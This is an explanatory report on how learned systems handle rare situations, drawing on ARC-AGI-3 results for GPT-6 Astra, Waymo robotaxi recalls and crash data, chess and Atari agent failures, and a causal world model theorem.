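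OpenAI had found the same effect of memory in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness then in use discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and once the record passed 175,000 characters it also dropped the oldest moves. Sol therefore had to work out much of the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced only about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also suggest that memory improves results.

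TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The article also corrects a widespread comparison, which TNW itself had printed, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent. Those scores come from different harnesses, and the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7 per cent.

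The headline goes too far, however. The adapter contains nothing about the games and only lets the model keep what it has already worked out. Human testers also remember why they made each move. With the same kind of memory, Sol reached only 38.3 per cent, though on different games, so most of the gap between that score and 99.9 per cent is probably due to the model.

Other harnesses do contain people's knowledge of the games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it. The strategies people had prepared didn't carry over, much like an Atari agent's.

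In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out any harness that developers made for the benchmark, but accepts general settings available to every customer. He concedes that this makes it harder to compare companies fairly, and wants the settings and costs reported alongside the scores.

### The case that general models shorten the tail

In 2019, Mitchell cited a Breakout agent that struggled when the paddle was raised, and six years later Blüml and colleagues found the same weakness in agents trained on one game. With the adapter, Astra finished all 55 games in the hidden set that ARC Prize uses for such tests. We can infer this from its score, because missing even the last level of one ten-level game would have lowered the average by a third of a point.

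At maximum effort it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, so its result did not come from trying everything. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. ARC Prize now finds that once a frontier model has understood how a game works, it usually needs about as many actions as people do.

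In a game called s5i5, the player clicks on controls to lengthen, shorten and turn coloured parts. Astra wrote in its notes what each control did, with its coordinates, and tracked the length of each part. It then listed the changes it planned to make, in order, in a shorthand it had made up. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how Opus 5 similarly translated tasks into algebra and came up with equations for reflections.

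In these games, a general way of finding out rules carries over from training. AlphaZero's knowledge of chess is in its parameters, and changing a rule makes part of it wrong. Astra's parameters stay fixed during a game, and its knowledge of that game is in the notes and reasoning it produces while playing, which it can revise after an unexpected result. The 2019 observation that learned skill doesn't transfer to unfamiliar rules remains true of agents that learn one game by practice, but it now looks wrong as a claim about learned systems in general.

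This could matter more for the long tail than additional data. On a power-law tail, more driving only slowly reduces the invented taxi fleet's 90 mistakes a day. A driving system that reasoned better about unfamiliar situations might mishandle one in a hundred of them instead of one in ten. It would then make 9 mistakes a day with no new data, and the benefit would extend to kinds of situations nobody had thought of. Liu and Feng hoped for something like this from models with broad training. A games benchmark can't establish the one-in-a-hundred figure, but ARC-AGI-3 makes their hope more credible.

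### Practice on similar games

The other reading of these scores is that the games are less new to the models than they look. Every game uses the same grid and colours and a subset of the same few actions, and 25 of the games are public. A developer could have a model invent thousands of similar games and train on them.

ARC Prize's precautions mainly protect the games themselves. It keeps 110 of the 135 hidden. Half of those are for a competition, and only a very small number of trusted parties get access to them. The other 55 are "semi-private" games used for the official scores. These have to pass through the companies' servers when ARC Prize tests a model, so it disables web search and requires the companies to agree not to retain any of the data. It acknowledges that some of the data may still leak over time. ARC Prize also keeps results on the public games off the official leaderboard.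 To show why, it released a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying recorded human moves.

None of this stops a company from training a model on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something similar happened, intentionally or not, with the two earlier sets of puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles written as grids of numbers, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours the puzzles use for these numbers, but the prompt had not mentioned them. This is good evidence that the model had seen such puzzles in training, though it doesn't show how much they contributed to its score. ARC Prize reports no comparable sign in its account of Astra.

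ARC Prize monitors the difference between scores on public and hidden games, which could indicate overfitting. But its documents give conflicting accounts of which games are harder. The paper describes the public games as clearly easier, while the current testing policy calls them harder than the semi-private ones. Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper. Until the relative difficulty is settled, researchers can't infer much about training from the gap. Outside researchers can't settle it because they have only the public games. *Schema* and *VISTA* (2026), a test of a new visual harness with Opus 5 and Sol, are both limited to these games.

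The early scores may also have understated what models could do. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five public games as short strings of text to test how much of the difficulty came from interpreting a grid. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than models. The researchers call the comparison crude because some of the puzzles are spatial and they could not copy them exactly. ARC Prize, however, had argued that models could see the grids well enough, since Opus 4.6 did so well on one game with the Duke harness. Both claims could be right, because a harness that runs code on the grid may make up for poor vision. If so, part of the rise since March reflects better handling of grids.

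Astra's result would still be meaningful even if Astra had practised heavily on similar games. CoinRun agents gained a real skill from practising on many levels, even though they ran past the coin when it was moved. Likewise, a model that had practised on thousands of invented grid games would still have to work out the rules of each new one, and the designers deliberately made the rules of the hidden games different. But such practice would make it uncertain how well the skill works outside games of this format. Language models' trouble with altered chess is a reason for caution, though those results come from much older models.

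### What the games leave out

ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calls Astra "a meaningful step change" in a statement on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. But ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and it said when it launched the benchmark that a top score would not prove this. It points out that the games are deterministic, with a narrow format and fixed goals, and that they don't represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". Mitchell sits on the academic panel that reviews ARC Prize's testing policy, though not its individual results. Her objection in the Yale Review essay, that fixed tasks miss the open-ended side of real work, applies to these games too.

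A player of ARC-AGI-3 knows that the game has a goal and that somebody has checked people can reach it, usually in a few minutes. Everything relevant is on the screen or follows from what has already appeared there. The game doesn't advance while the player thinks, and a mistake wastes only a few actions. Exploring is therefore a good strategy. A driver on a public road can't try several manoeuvres to find out what a cyclist will do, and the traffic keeps moving while the driver thinks.

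The thinking was also expensive. Astra's best run in the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. These costs may fall quickly, and the adapter run was cheaper at $18,817. But a system that has to react within a second would still have limited time to reason.

The number of games is also small for studying rare failures. By the rule of three, success in all 55 games is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3/55, or about one game in 18, even among games of the same kind.

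## Robotaxis: learned driving on public roads

Driverless cars face the conditions that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out, and their mistakes can kill people. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first labelled her a vehicle, then switched between labels that included "other" and bicycle. With each new label it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not infer from her movement that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. The software detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, and a built-in one-second delay, meant to prevent needless emergency braking,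 used up most of that time. The safety driver had been looking at her phone.

People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so this situation was foreseeable, but the software's description of the road left it out, just as the rules of chess don't cover players' fingers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, count the crash as one of two that were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down a company's programme. In the other, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle had knocked her into its path.

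### Waymo's fleet and its recalls

Waymo now runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Its cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020. In 2024 they drove 20.9 million there, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5 million in Los Angeles. By June 2026 the company claimed more than 170 million autonomous miles, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. That is still short of the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but a person driving 13,000 miles a year would need about 13,000 years to drive 170 million miles.

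In November 2026, Waymo's robotaxi service covered 15 American cities (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). More than 1,000 of its cars were in Los Angeles (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

Waymo's recalls are the best record of what has gone wrong. American law requires a carmaker that finds a safety defect to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, even if it has already fixed every car. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes one such recall, which Waymo filed months after sending out the fix as a software update. The table lists that recall and the main ones since.

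| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers at low speed | Software update, late 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for school buses, then drove past them | Software update, November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded road but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | Software update, June 2026 |
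| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove into closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips until a fix is ready |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after a police officer had stopped the car | Software update, September to November 2026 |

Waymo writes the recall reports itself, and they describe how the cars behaved without identifying which parts of the software are learned. The reports are therefore evidence about the whole driving system, which uses a lot of machine learning, but they don't prove that the learning was at fault in each case.

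### School buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on while the arm was still out.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the cause. The software includes features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. A Waymo release dated 20 August 2025 changed a different part of the software, which predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to let it through. Stopping for school buses and not obstructing buses are both good rules, and the older software had followed both without this problem.

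The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then continued past it. Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour in October, after noticing that it had become more frequent. The company sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions. Meanwhile, Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents documented in Austin, Texas. She asked whether the company had stopped operating at the times in question, as it had been asked to do.

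Waymo's update does not seem to have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had failed, and most of the violations NHTSA is looking at happened after Waymo said the update was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. These later violations may have a different cause from the one Waymo found, in which case the update could have worked as intended and cars could still have passed buses.

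Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do before deciding on the recall. But a person who has stopped for a bus and is watching children cross would rarely conclude that the bus driver wants to get past.

### Flooded roads and dark traffic lights

Mitchell's 2019 examples of long-tail situations included a flooded road and traffic lights out because of a power failure. Waymo's cars have since had trouble with both.

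On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross but drove on at reduced speed. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away and that the incident happened in San Antonio, Texas.

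The car had detected the danger, so it is not clear that more examples of what floods look like would have helped. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, but the software failed to treat deep water differently. Some people make the same mistake because depth is hard to judge from the surface. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. This narrowed the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars are meant to work, but did not change how they handled floods. When Waymo filed the recall, it was still developing a permanent remedy.

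The power cut came earlier, in San Francisco in December 2025, and forced Waymo to suspend its service. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes this to the cars not knowing how to drive without working signals. Waymo said at the time that its cars instead treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 that day, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before proceeding. With lights out across much of the city, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars sat in the road. Waymo said it would give the software information about power cuts so that the cars could proceed more decisively.

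If that account is right, the cars could handle a dark traffic light, and the rare event was thousands of dark lights on one day. Testing the cars at one dark junction at a time would have revealed few problems. Mitchell's list has one entry for a power failure, but the difficulty depended on how many junctions lost power at once.

### Closed freeway lanes

In November 2025, Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways, which look easier to drive than city streets because they have no pedestrians or oncoming traffic. The following spring, its cars began driving into parts of freeways that road crews had closed.

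NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents involving Waymo cars. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and entered construction zones. The road authorities had planned these closures, so a current map could have included them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane.

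According to the report, the software in the Bay Area incidents may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the second case, a car might detect the cones and still drive between them because the software rated braking or staying in its lane as more dangerous. That resembles the incidents with the flood and the school buses, where the software had the relevant information but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

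Waymo took its cars off freeways again and began sending out new software on 16 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, prioritized them over other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June. In August the company expanded its service across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

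The problem returned in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises recall filings 26E086000 and 26E087000, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The total was 11 in six weeks, compared with 13 in the spring. The June update did not stop these incidents, and without the number of freeway trips in each period, the counts can't show whether it made them less likely.

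Three of Waymo's cars entered a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the company's permits, banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesman called them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. The company pointed out that the US 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it suspended freeway driving in its other markets as well.

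Koopman had criticised this pattern of repairs before the autumn incidents. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he argues that the failures cast doubt on how the company checks its quick fixes before relying on them. He asks whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which one network handles everything from the sensor data to the steering, has made repairs harder. The recall reports don't contain an answer, but they do show why such repairs are hard to test. A company can replay the incidents that led to a fix and confirm that the car now handles them correctly, but the next closure will have different signs, cones and traffic.

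### Police, crowds and fireworks

The DMV's other reason for the ban was an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to get past the California Highway Patrol during a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake. This opens a gap in the traffic in which workers can remove debris or clear an accident.

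Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one after moving to California. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car because he understood that an officer swerving with flashing lights did not want to be overtaken. One driver's recollection doesn't measure how people behave, but it is a good example of what Mitchell means by common sense. Hogan could use what he knew about police officers to work out the purpose of a manoeuvre he did not know.

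The second recall of November 2026 stems from a crash on 8 May at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled to a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and that the instruction still applied, but the car acted as if the instruction had lapsed once the officer was out of view. The persistence of objects is part of the core knowledge behind ARC-AGI-3's games. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November.

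On 4 July 2026 a Waymo car drove into a junction where people were setting off illegal fireworks and ran over one of the fireworks. ZURB's *NHTSA to robotaxi makers*, a post by a design company, adds that other Waymo cars ran out of charge while idling in traffic that weekend, and that crews had to tow them away. The account is second-hand and mentions no specific fix. The fireworks were an unusual sight for a driving system, whereas the cars that ran out of charge were stuck in ordinary holiday traffic for unusually long, and no single moment of it would have been unusual input for the software.

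### Whether a foreseen situation can be unexpected

Designers of driverless cars would have known that roads flood, traffic lights fail, and police officers direct traffic by hand. Mitchell defined the long tail as a range of unexpected situations, but she had published two of these examples years earlier.

The word fits if it refers to a particular trip. Everyone knows that roads sometimes flood, but people seldom have reason to expect a flood on a given trip. Mitchell probably meant it this way, since she ranked her situations by how likely a car is to meet them. Anticipating a situation also does not solve it. Waymo had a team inventing rare situations in 2015, but thinking of a flood is much easier than building a car that responds properly to one.

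NHTSA (2026) documented driverless cars that entered active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, objected to the industry's term for such situations, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and that failing to handle them is a "functional insufficiency". He said that NHTSA would meet the developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) notes that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines or jail, but that it was unclear what NHTSA would do to a company.

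TNW makes the same objection about construction zones. It calls them a daily feature of American freeways, although in the previous sentence it says Waymo's expansion is exposing edge cases faster than the software can cope. Waymo attributed its latest closed-lane incidents to unusual circumstances.

Morrison is right about the frequency for a large fleet. A kind of emergency scene that a person meets once in 60 years of driving would have come up more than 200 times in the 170 million miles driven by Waymo, which also trains and tests the software.

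His objection does not remove the engineering problem, because emergency scenes differ in ways that matter to a car. An ambulance may be approaching from behind or parked across two lanes, and an officer may be standing in the open or hidden behind a truck. Such scenes are common, but many of the specific combinations are rare, as with Koopman's child in a raincoat. An engineer could fairly call the hidden officer an edge case, but developers who use the term for police directing traffic in general make the failure sound less avoidable than it was.

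How a company sorts situations also affects what people can reasonably ask of it. A developer can't test a car on a situation nobody has thought of, so people can ask only that the car respond cautiously. But Waymo could have staged closed lanes, floods and hand signals as often as it liked before offering rides where they occur. It may well have done so, in which case its tests did not include the variations that caused the trouble.

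### The crash record

The best independent evidence indicates that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. It comes from a preprint by Teoh and colleagues for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, and covers July 2021 to December 2024.

Comparing the two crash rates is difficult because people and companies report different things. Developers had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact, including a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. People report only about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues took 1,692 records, merged duplicates to get 977 incidents, and removed those that happened off public roads, were not crashes or did not involve the automation. That left 736 with usable descriptions, which they read to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash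 to the police, ignoring how expensive the car's sensors were. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they did.

Only 22 per cent of the incidents passed this test. They included 89 Waymo crashes, 64 of them without a human driver, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's cars had covered about 50 million miles without a driver, so those 64 crashes amount to about 1.3 per million miles. People driving in the same areas had about 4 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, and its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often.

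With 64 crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere between about 60 and 76 per cent, according to the relative-error formula that Kalra and Paddock used for deaths. The researchers' judgements about which crashes people would report add uncertainty that is harder to measure. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than people's in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller difference in San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher, a result AutoGuide included in its headline, *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. The Austin figure is based on very little driving, because Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024.

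The study left out freeways for both groups because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time, so it can't be used to compare the cars with people on freeways. It also did not match the two groups by time of day or type of vehicle. It ends before the school-bus fault, the flood and the freeway incidents, so it doesn't measure how safe the later software is.

In Waymo's own comparison, which is even more favourable, its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers, and 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians. (The thirteenfold reduction in serious crashes that TNW quotes is the same claim, since one-thirteenth is about 8 per cent.) Teoh and colleagues describe two ways Waymo's researchers have dealt with unreported crashes. One is to add an estimate of them to the human total, assuming that these crashes resemble the minor incidents Waymo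 has to report. The other is to count only crashes that nearly always get recorded, such as those in which an airbag goes off. This avoids the assumption but leaves far fewer crashes to compare.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but the IIHS researchers used their own method and also found a large reduction. Both analyses depend on mileage data that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Its competitors release little or none, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. The IIHS researchers also warn that reading every description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

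### How a safer fleet can fail where people don't

Robotaxis have a low crash rate despite their strange failures because those failures mostly happen in rare situations. Most driving is ordinary, and people crash in ordinary situations because they are tired, drunk or looking at a phone. A car that is never distracted avoids many of those crashes, which can easily outweigh its poor handling of situations it seldom meets.

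Suppose people have 3.9 crashes per million miles in ordinary situations and 0.1 in rare ones, while a robotaxi fleet has 1.0 and 0.3. This split is invented, but the fleet's total of 1.3, compared with 4.0 for people, is in line with the IIHS result. The fleet still crashes three times as often as people in rare situations, and the total doesn't show this.

The total also leaves out most of the incidents in this section. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash rate, and neither does one that delays an ambulance, even if a patient dies as a result. The freeway incidents in the recall reports caused no collisions. This could mean that the cars are good at avoiding obstacles even in places where they shouldn't be driving, which Hogan thinks is often the case. Or a few dozen incidents may be too few for a rare but severe outcome to have occurred yet, which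 would be the DMV's reason for not waiting.

In other cases it is hard to know what a person would have done. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off. According to NHTSA, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. Many human drivers would have hit the child too, perhaps at a higher speed. But a careful driver might already have slowed to a crawl, because a double-parked car outside a school, like Hofstadter's bouncing football, is a sign that a child may run out. A lower crash rate than the average driver's is an important achievement for a fleet, but it doesn't establish whether this crash was avoidable.

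### One fault in every car

In each recall report, Waymo says that 100 per cent of the affected vehicles have the defect. The cars run the same software, so a situation that one mishandles is likely to cause trouble for others too. That explains why the freeway incidents came in groups of five, seven and three.

Human drivers' mistakes are less closely connected. If each of seven drivers had a 1 in 20 chance of driving through a badly marked closure, and they decided independently, the chance of all seven doing so would be about 1 in 1.3 billion. Real drivers are not fully independent, because the same signs confuse many people and drivers follow the car in front. But they have different habits and experience, and after one makes a mistake, the others often notice and avoid it. Waymo's cars differ only in things like their exact position and the traffic around them. Those differences may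 be enough for some cars to get through a situation safely, but they give much less protection than the variety among human drivers.

Because the cars share software, a fault in handling one unusual local situation can cause many errors. The August 2025 release reached the fleet in mid-September, and within about two months the company had received its 12 citations. An update that corrects one behaviour can damage another in every car at once, so miles driven on earlier releases are weaker evidence about the new one. The 50 million miles in the IIHS study were all driven on software older than the release that caused the school-bus fault.

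Fixes spread through the fleet in the same way. Waymo restricted every car on the day of the flood, and it took 12 days to install the school-bus fix across the fleet. 3,000 human drivers could not be retrained that quickly. But this speed helps only if the company has found the real cause, and cars kept passing school buses and entering closed lanes after updates had reached the whole fleet.

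## Why learned behaviour fails in rare situations: the cases compared

A repair lasts only if somebody has found the cause of the failure, and the four cases do not obviously share one.

| Case | Inside or outside the rules | How the situation arises | Do people do better? | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Inside | Seldom in ordinary play, though people also look for it | In fortresses, yes; in most other positions, no | Practice from such positions helped a lot, a varied team and more search only a little |
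| Atari and CoinRun | Outside: something the game kept fixed changes | Experimenters choose it | Usually, in Atari | More levels, but only if they varied in the right respect |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The player has to discover the rules | Designers choose it | Not any more, compared with the best model | More capable general models, and memory |
| Robotaxis | Outside | By chance | Probably in many of the reported incidents, but people crash more overall | Software updates, though some failures came back |

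Whether a situation arises by chance or because someone sets it up affects how often a system fails, but doesn't explain why it fails.

There are four common explanations for why learned behaviour fails in rare situations: training contained too few examples of the situation, the system learned a shortcut, it encountered too few states during practice, or it has no model of how the world works.

### Too few examples

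CoinRun fits the simplest explanation well, because agents trained on more levels solved more new ones. The chess puzzles also fit, because AlphaZero solved nearly all of them once some of its practice games started from the puzzle positions.

But the number of examples is often a poor guide to where a system will go wrong. AlphaZero had trained on almost none of the positions in which it beat Stockfish. Waymo's school-bus fault began after a change to another part of the software, so a shortage of school buses in the data probably didn't cause it.

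The number of examples seems to matter less than whether they vary in the respect that later changes. Moving the coin in a few of CoinRun's training levels helped the agent learn to pursue the coin, which it could not have learned from any number of levels with the coin in its usual place.

### Shortcuts

The best evidence for shortcuts comes from Pong, because researchers identified the misleading cue (the opponent's paddle), removed it and saw scores collapse. In CoinRun, researchers likewise showed that agents were heading right rather than looking for the coin.

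One could also describe the chess failures as shortcuts. A player with an extra queen and two extra rooks nearly always wins, so a network that mostly counted pieces would do well in training and misjudge Penrose's fortress. But this is a guess about the network, and the idea of a shortcut explains nothing if it covers every wrong lesson a system might learn. The idea is most useful when someone can name the cue beforehand and predict which change will make the system fail. Nobody has done this for the Atari agents that could not cross a road after the traffic stopped.

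The flooded road in San Antonio is evidence against this explanation, because the car had detected the water and there is no sign that it relied on a misleading cue.

### Practice that visits too few states

Any program that learns by practising, as AlphaZero does in self-play, gets little experience of situations that its own behaviour doesn't lead to. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, used simulated walking robots to test how much this matters. One agent controlled the robot for a while, and then another took over in mid-stride. The physics and the task stayed the same throughout.

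The researchers trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four robots and four training methods. Each agent made 200 runs, and the researchers kept the 100 with the highest scores and took five moments from each. The other agents for that robot then had to carry on from those moments without falling. The original agents could nearly always do so, so the robot was not already falling.

The table gives failure rates for three of the training methods. In each cell, the first figure is for agents continuing from their own states. The second is for agents taking over from others trained by the same method, identically except for the random numbers used.

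| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (two legs, two arms) | 0.9% → 38.0% | 0.6% → 60.5% | 3.9% → 81.6% |
| Walker (two legs) | 0.8% → 26.9% | 0.3% → 36.9% | 0.0% → 70.1% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.4% → 32.6% | 0.5% → 19.8% | 0.9% → 56.5% |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.6% → 2.7% | 1.1% → 10.0% | 1.0% → 3.5% |

Lan and colleagues watched the robots and saw that each agent held its upper body in its own posture and balanced around that. An agent taking over therefore had to move from another agent's posture to its own without falling. Ant was the exception, probably because a robot with four legs is hard to tip over. The fourth training method prepares agents for small errors in what they observe, but this did not prepare them for another agent's posture. On Humanoid, agents trained with this method failed in 77 per cent of handovers from one another.

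The researchers suggest that the agents had memorised actions for a limited set of states instead of learning to balance. The failures alone don't establish this, because an agent might be able to balance, but only near its usual posture. The study also didn't test people, who might fall off too if they took over a stranger's bicycle halfway round a corner.

The remedies are better evidence that the choice of practice states matters. When SAC agents could start some practice runs from the states of eight other agents, their failure rate on Humanoid fell from 38.0 to 11.4 per cent. With only one other agent, it rose to 55.7 per cent, perhaps because they learned that agent's habits too closely. Another method, which needed less computation, cut the rate to 5.8 per cent by restarting an agent from promising moments in its own earlier runs, choosing those where it now expected to do worst. These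 agents practised for the same three million steps as the original ones, so they improved because of where they practised.

This explanation fits chess, where self-play rarely reaches the positions that cause trouble. It can't explain the raised paddle, because nothing a player does in ordinary Breakout can raise it. It also does little to explain the robotaxis' failures, since a car's own driving hardly affects whether a road floods or a police officer steps into a junction.

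### No model of how the world works

Mitchell argues that these systems fail because they do not understand why things happen. The Waymo car that moved off when traffic hid the police officer fits her view. So do the successes of the Schema Network and Astra, which both worked out rules for how a game behaves.

AlphaZero is an awkward case for her. Its search uses the exact rules of chess, so it models the result of each move perfectly, but it still misjudged fortresses because it could not work out where a long series of moves would lead.

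Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. This supports a version of Mitchell's claim. A causal model records which things directly influence which others, and how strongly, so it can be used to predict what would happen if someone changed one of them. Correlations are not enough for this. Windscreen wipers and floods often occur together, but switching on the wipers does not flood the road.

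The changes in the theorem are local interventions, each of which fixes or alters one part of the environment by a rule that doesn't depend on anything else. The agent has to cope with all such changes to every relevant part of the environment, and with every random mixture of them. It is told which change applies, but the theorem also covers agents that can cope without being told, since that is harder.

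An invented example shows how the proof works. A car that cannot see the road must choose whether to drive or wait. Driving earns 1 point if the road is clear and loses 4 if it is flooded, while waiting earns nothing. An observer knows these scores and wants to find *p*, the probability that heavy rain floods the road, using only the car's decisions.

The observer tells the car that there is a probability *q* of heavy rain, and that otherwise somebody has made sure the road is clear. The expected score for driving is

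q[(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4)] + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − 5pq

The car should drive while this is positive and wait once it is negative. The observer gradually raises *q*. If the car switches from driving to waiting at *q* = 0.5, then 1 − 2.5*p* = 0, so *p* = 0.4. A similar test for dry weather, this time mixing in deliberately flooded roads, might give 0.05. Since the two figures differ, rain must influence flooding. The observer learns this without seeing any rain or floods. The proof repeats this kind of step for everything that affects the score, directly or indirectly.

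Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for some regret (lost score). If the car's regret can be as high as 0.1, a switch at *q* = 0.5 shows only that *p* is between 0.36 and 0.44. Doubling this limit doubles the width of the range. Influences too weak to distinguish from the error go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model contains enough information to find good decisions after any such change.

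The theorem makes two other important assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score, as driving does not cause rain. This assumption holds for labelling a photograph but not for chess, Atari games or most of driving. The best decision must also depend on how likely different conditions are, since a car for which waiting was always best would not need a model of anything. The result holds for "almost all" environments, excluding finely balanced ones where some influence happens to make no difference to the expected score.

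### What the theorem leaves open

Each system in the four cases has proved robust only to some changes. Richens and Everitt expect that one could recover part of a causal model from such a system, but their theorem doesn't establish how much. The theorem does imply that a system without a good causal model must do badly after some change. That change might never happen on a road, so a car with large gaps in its model could still have an excellent record. A car that copes with floods and snowmen may still have learned nothing about traffic breaks.

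The theorem is also about what an observer could work out from an agent's behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that it does not establish how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. An impossibly large table listing the right decision for every change would satisfy the theorem.

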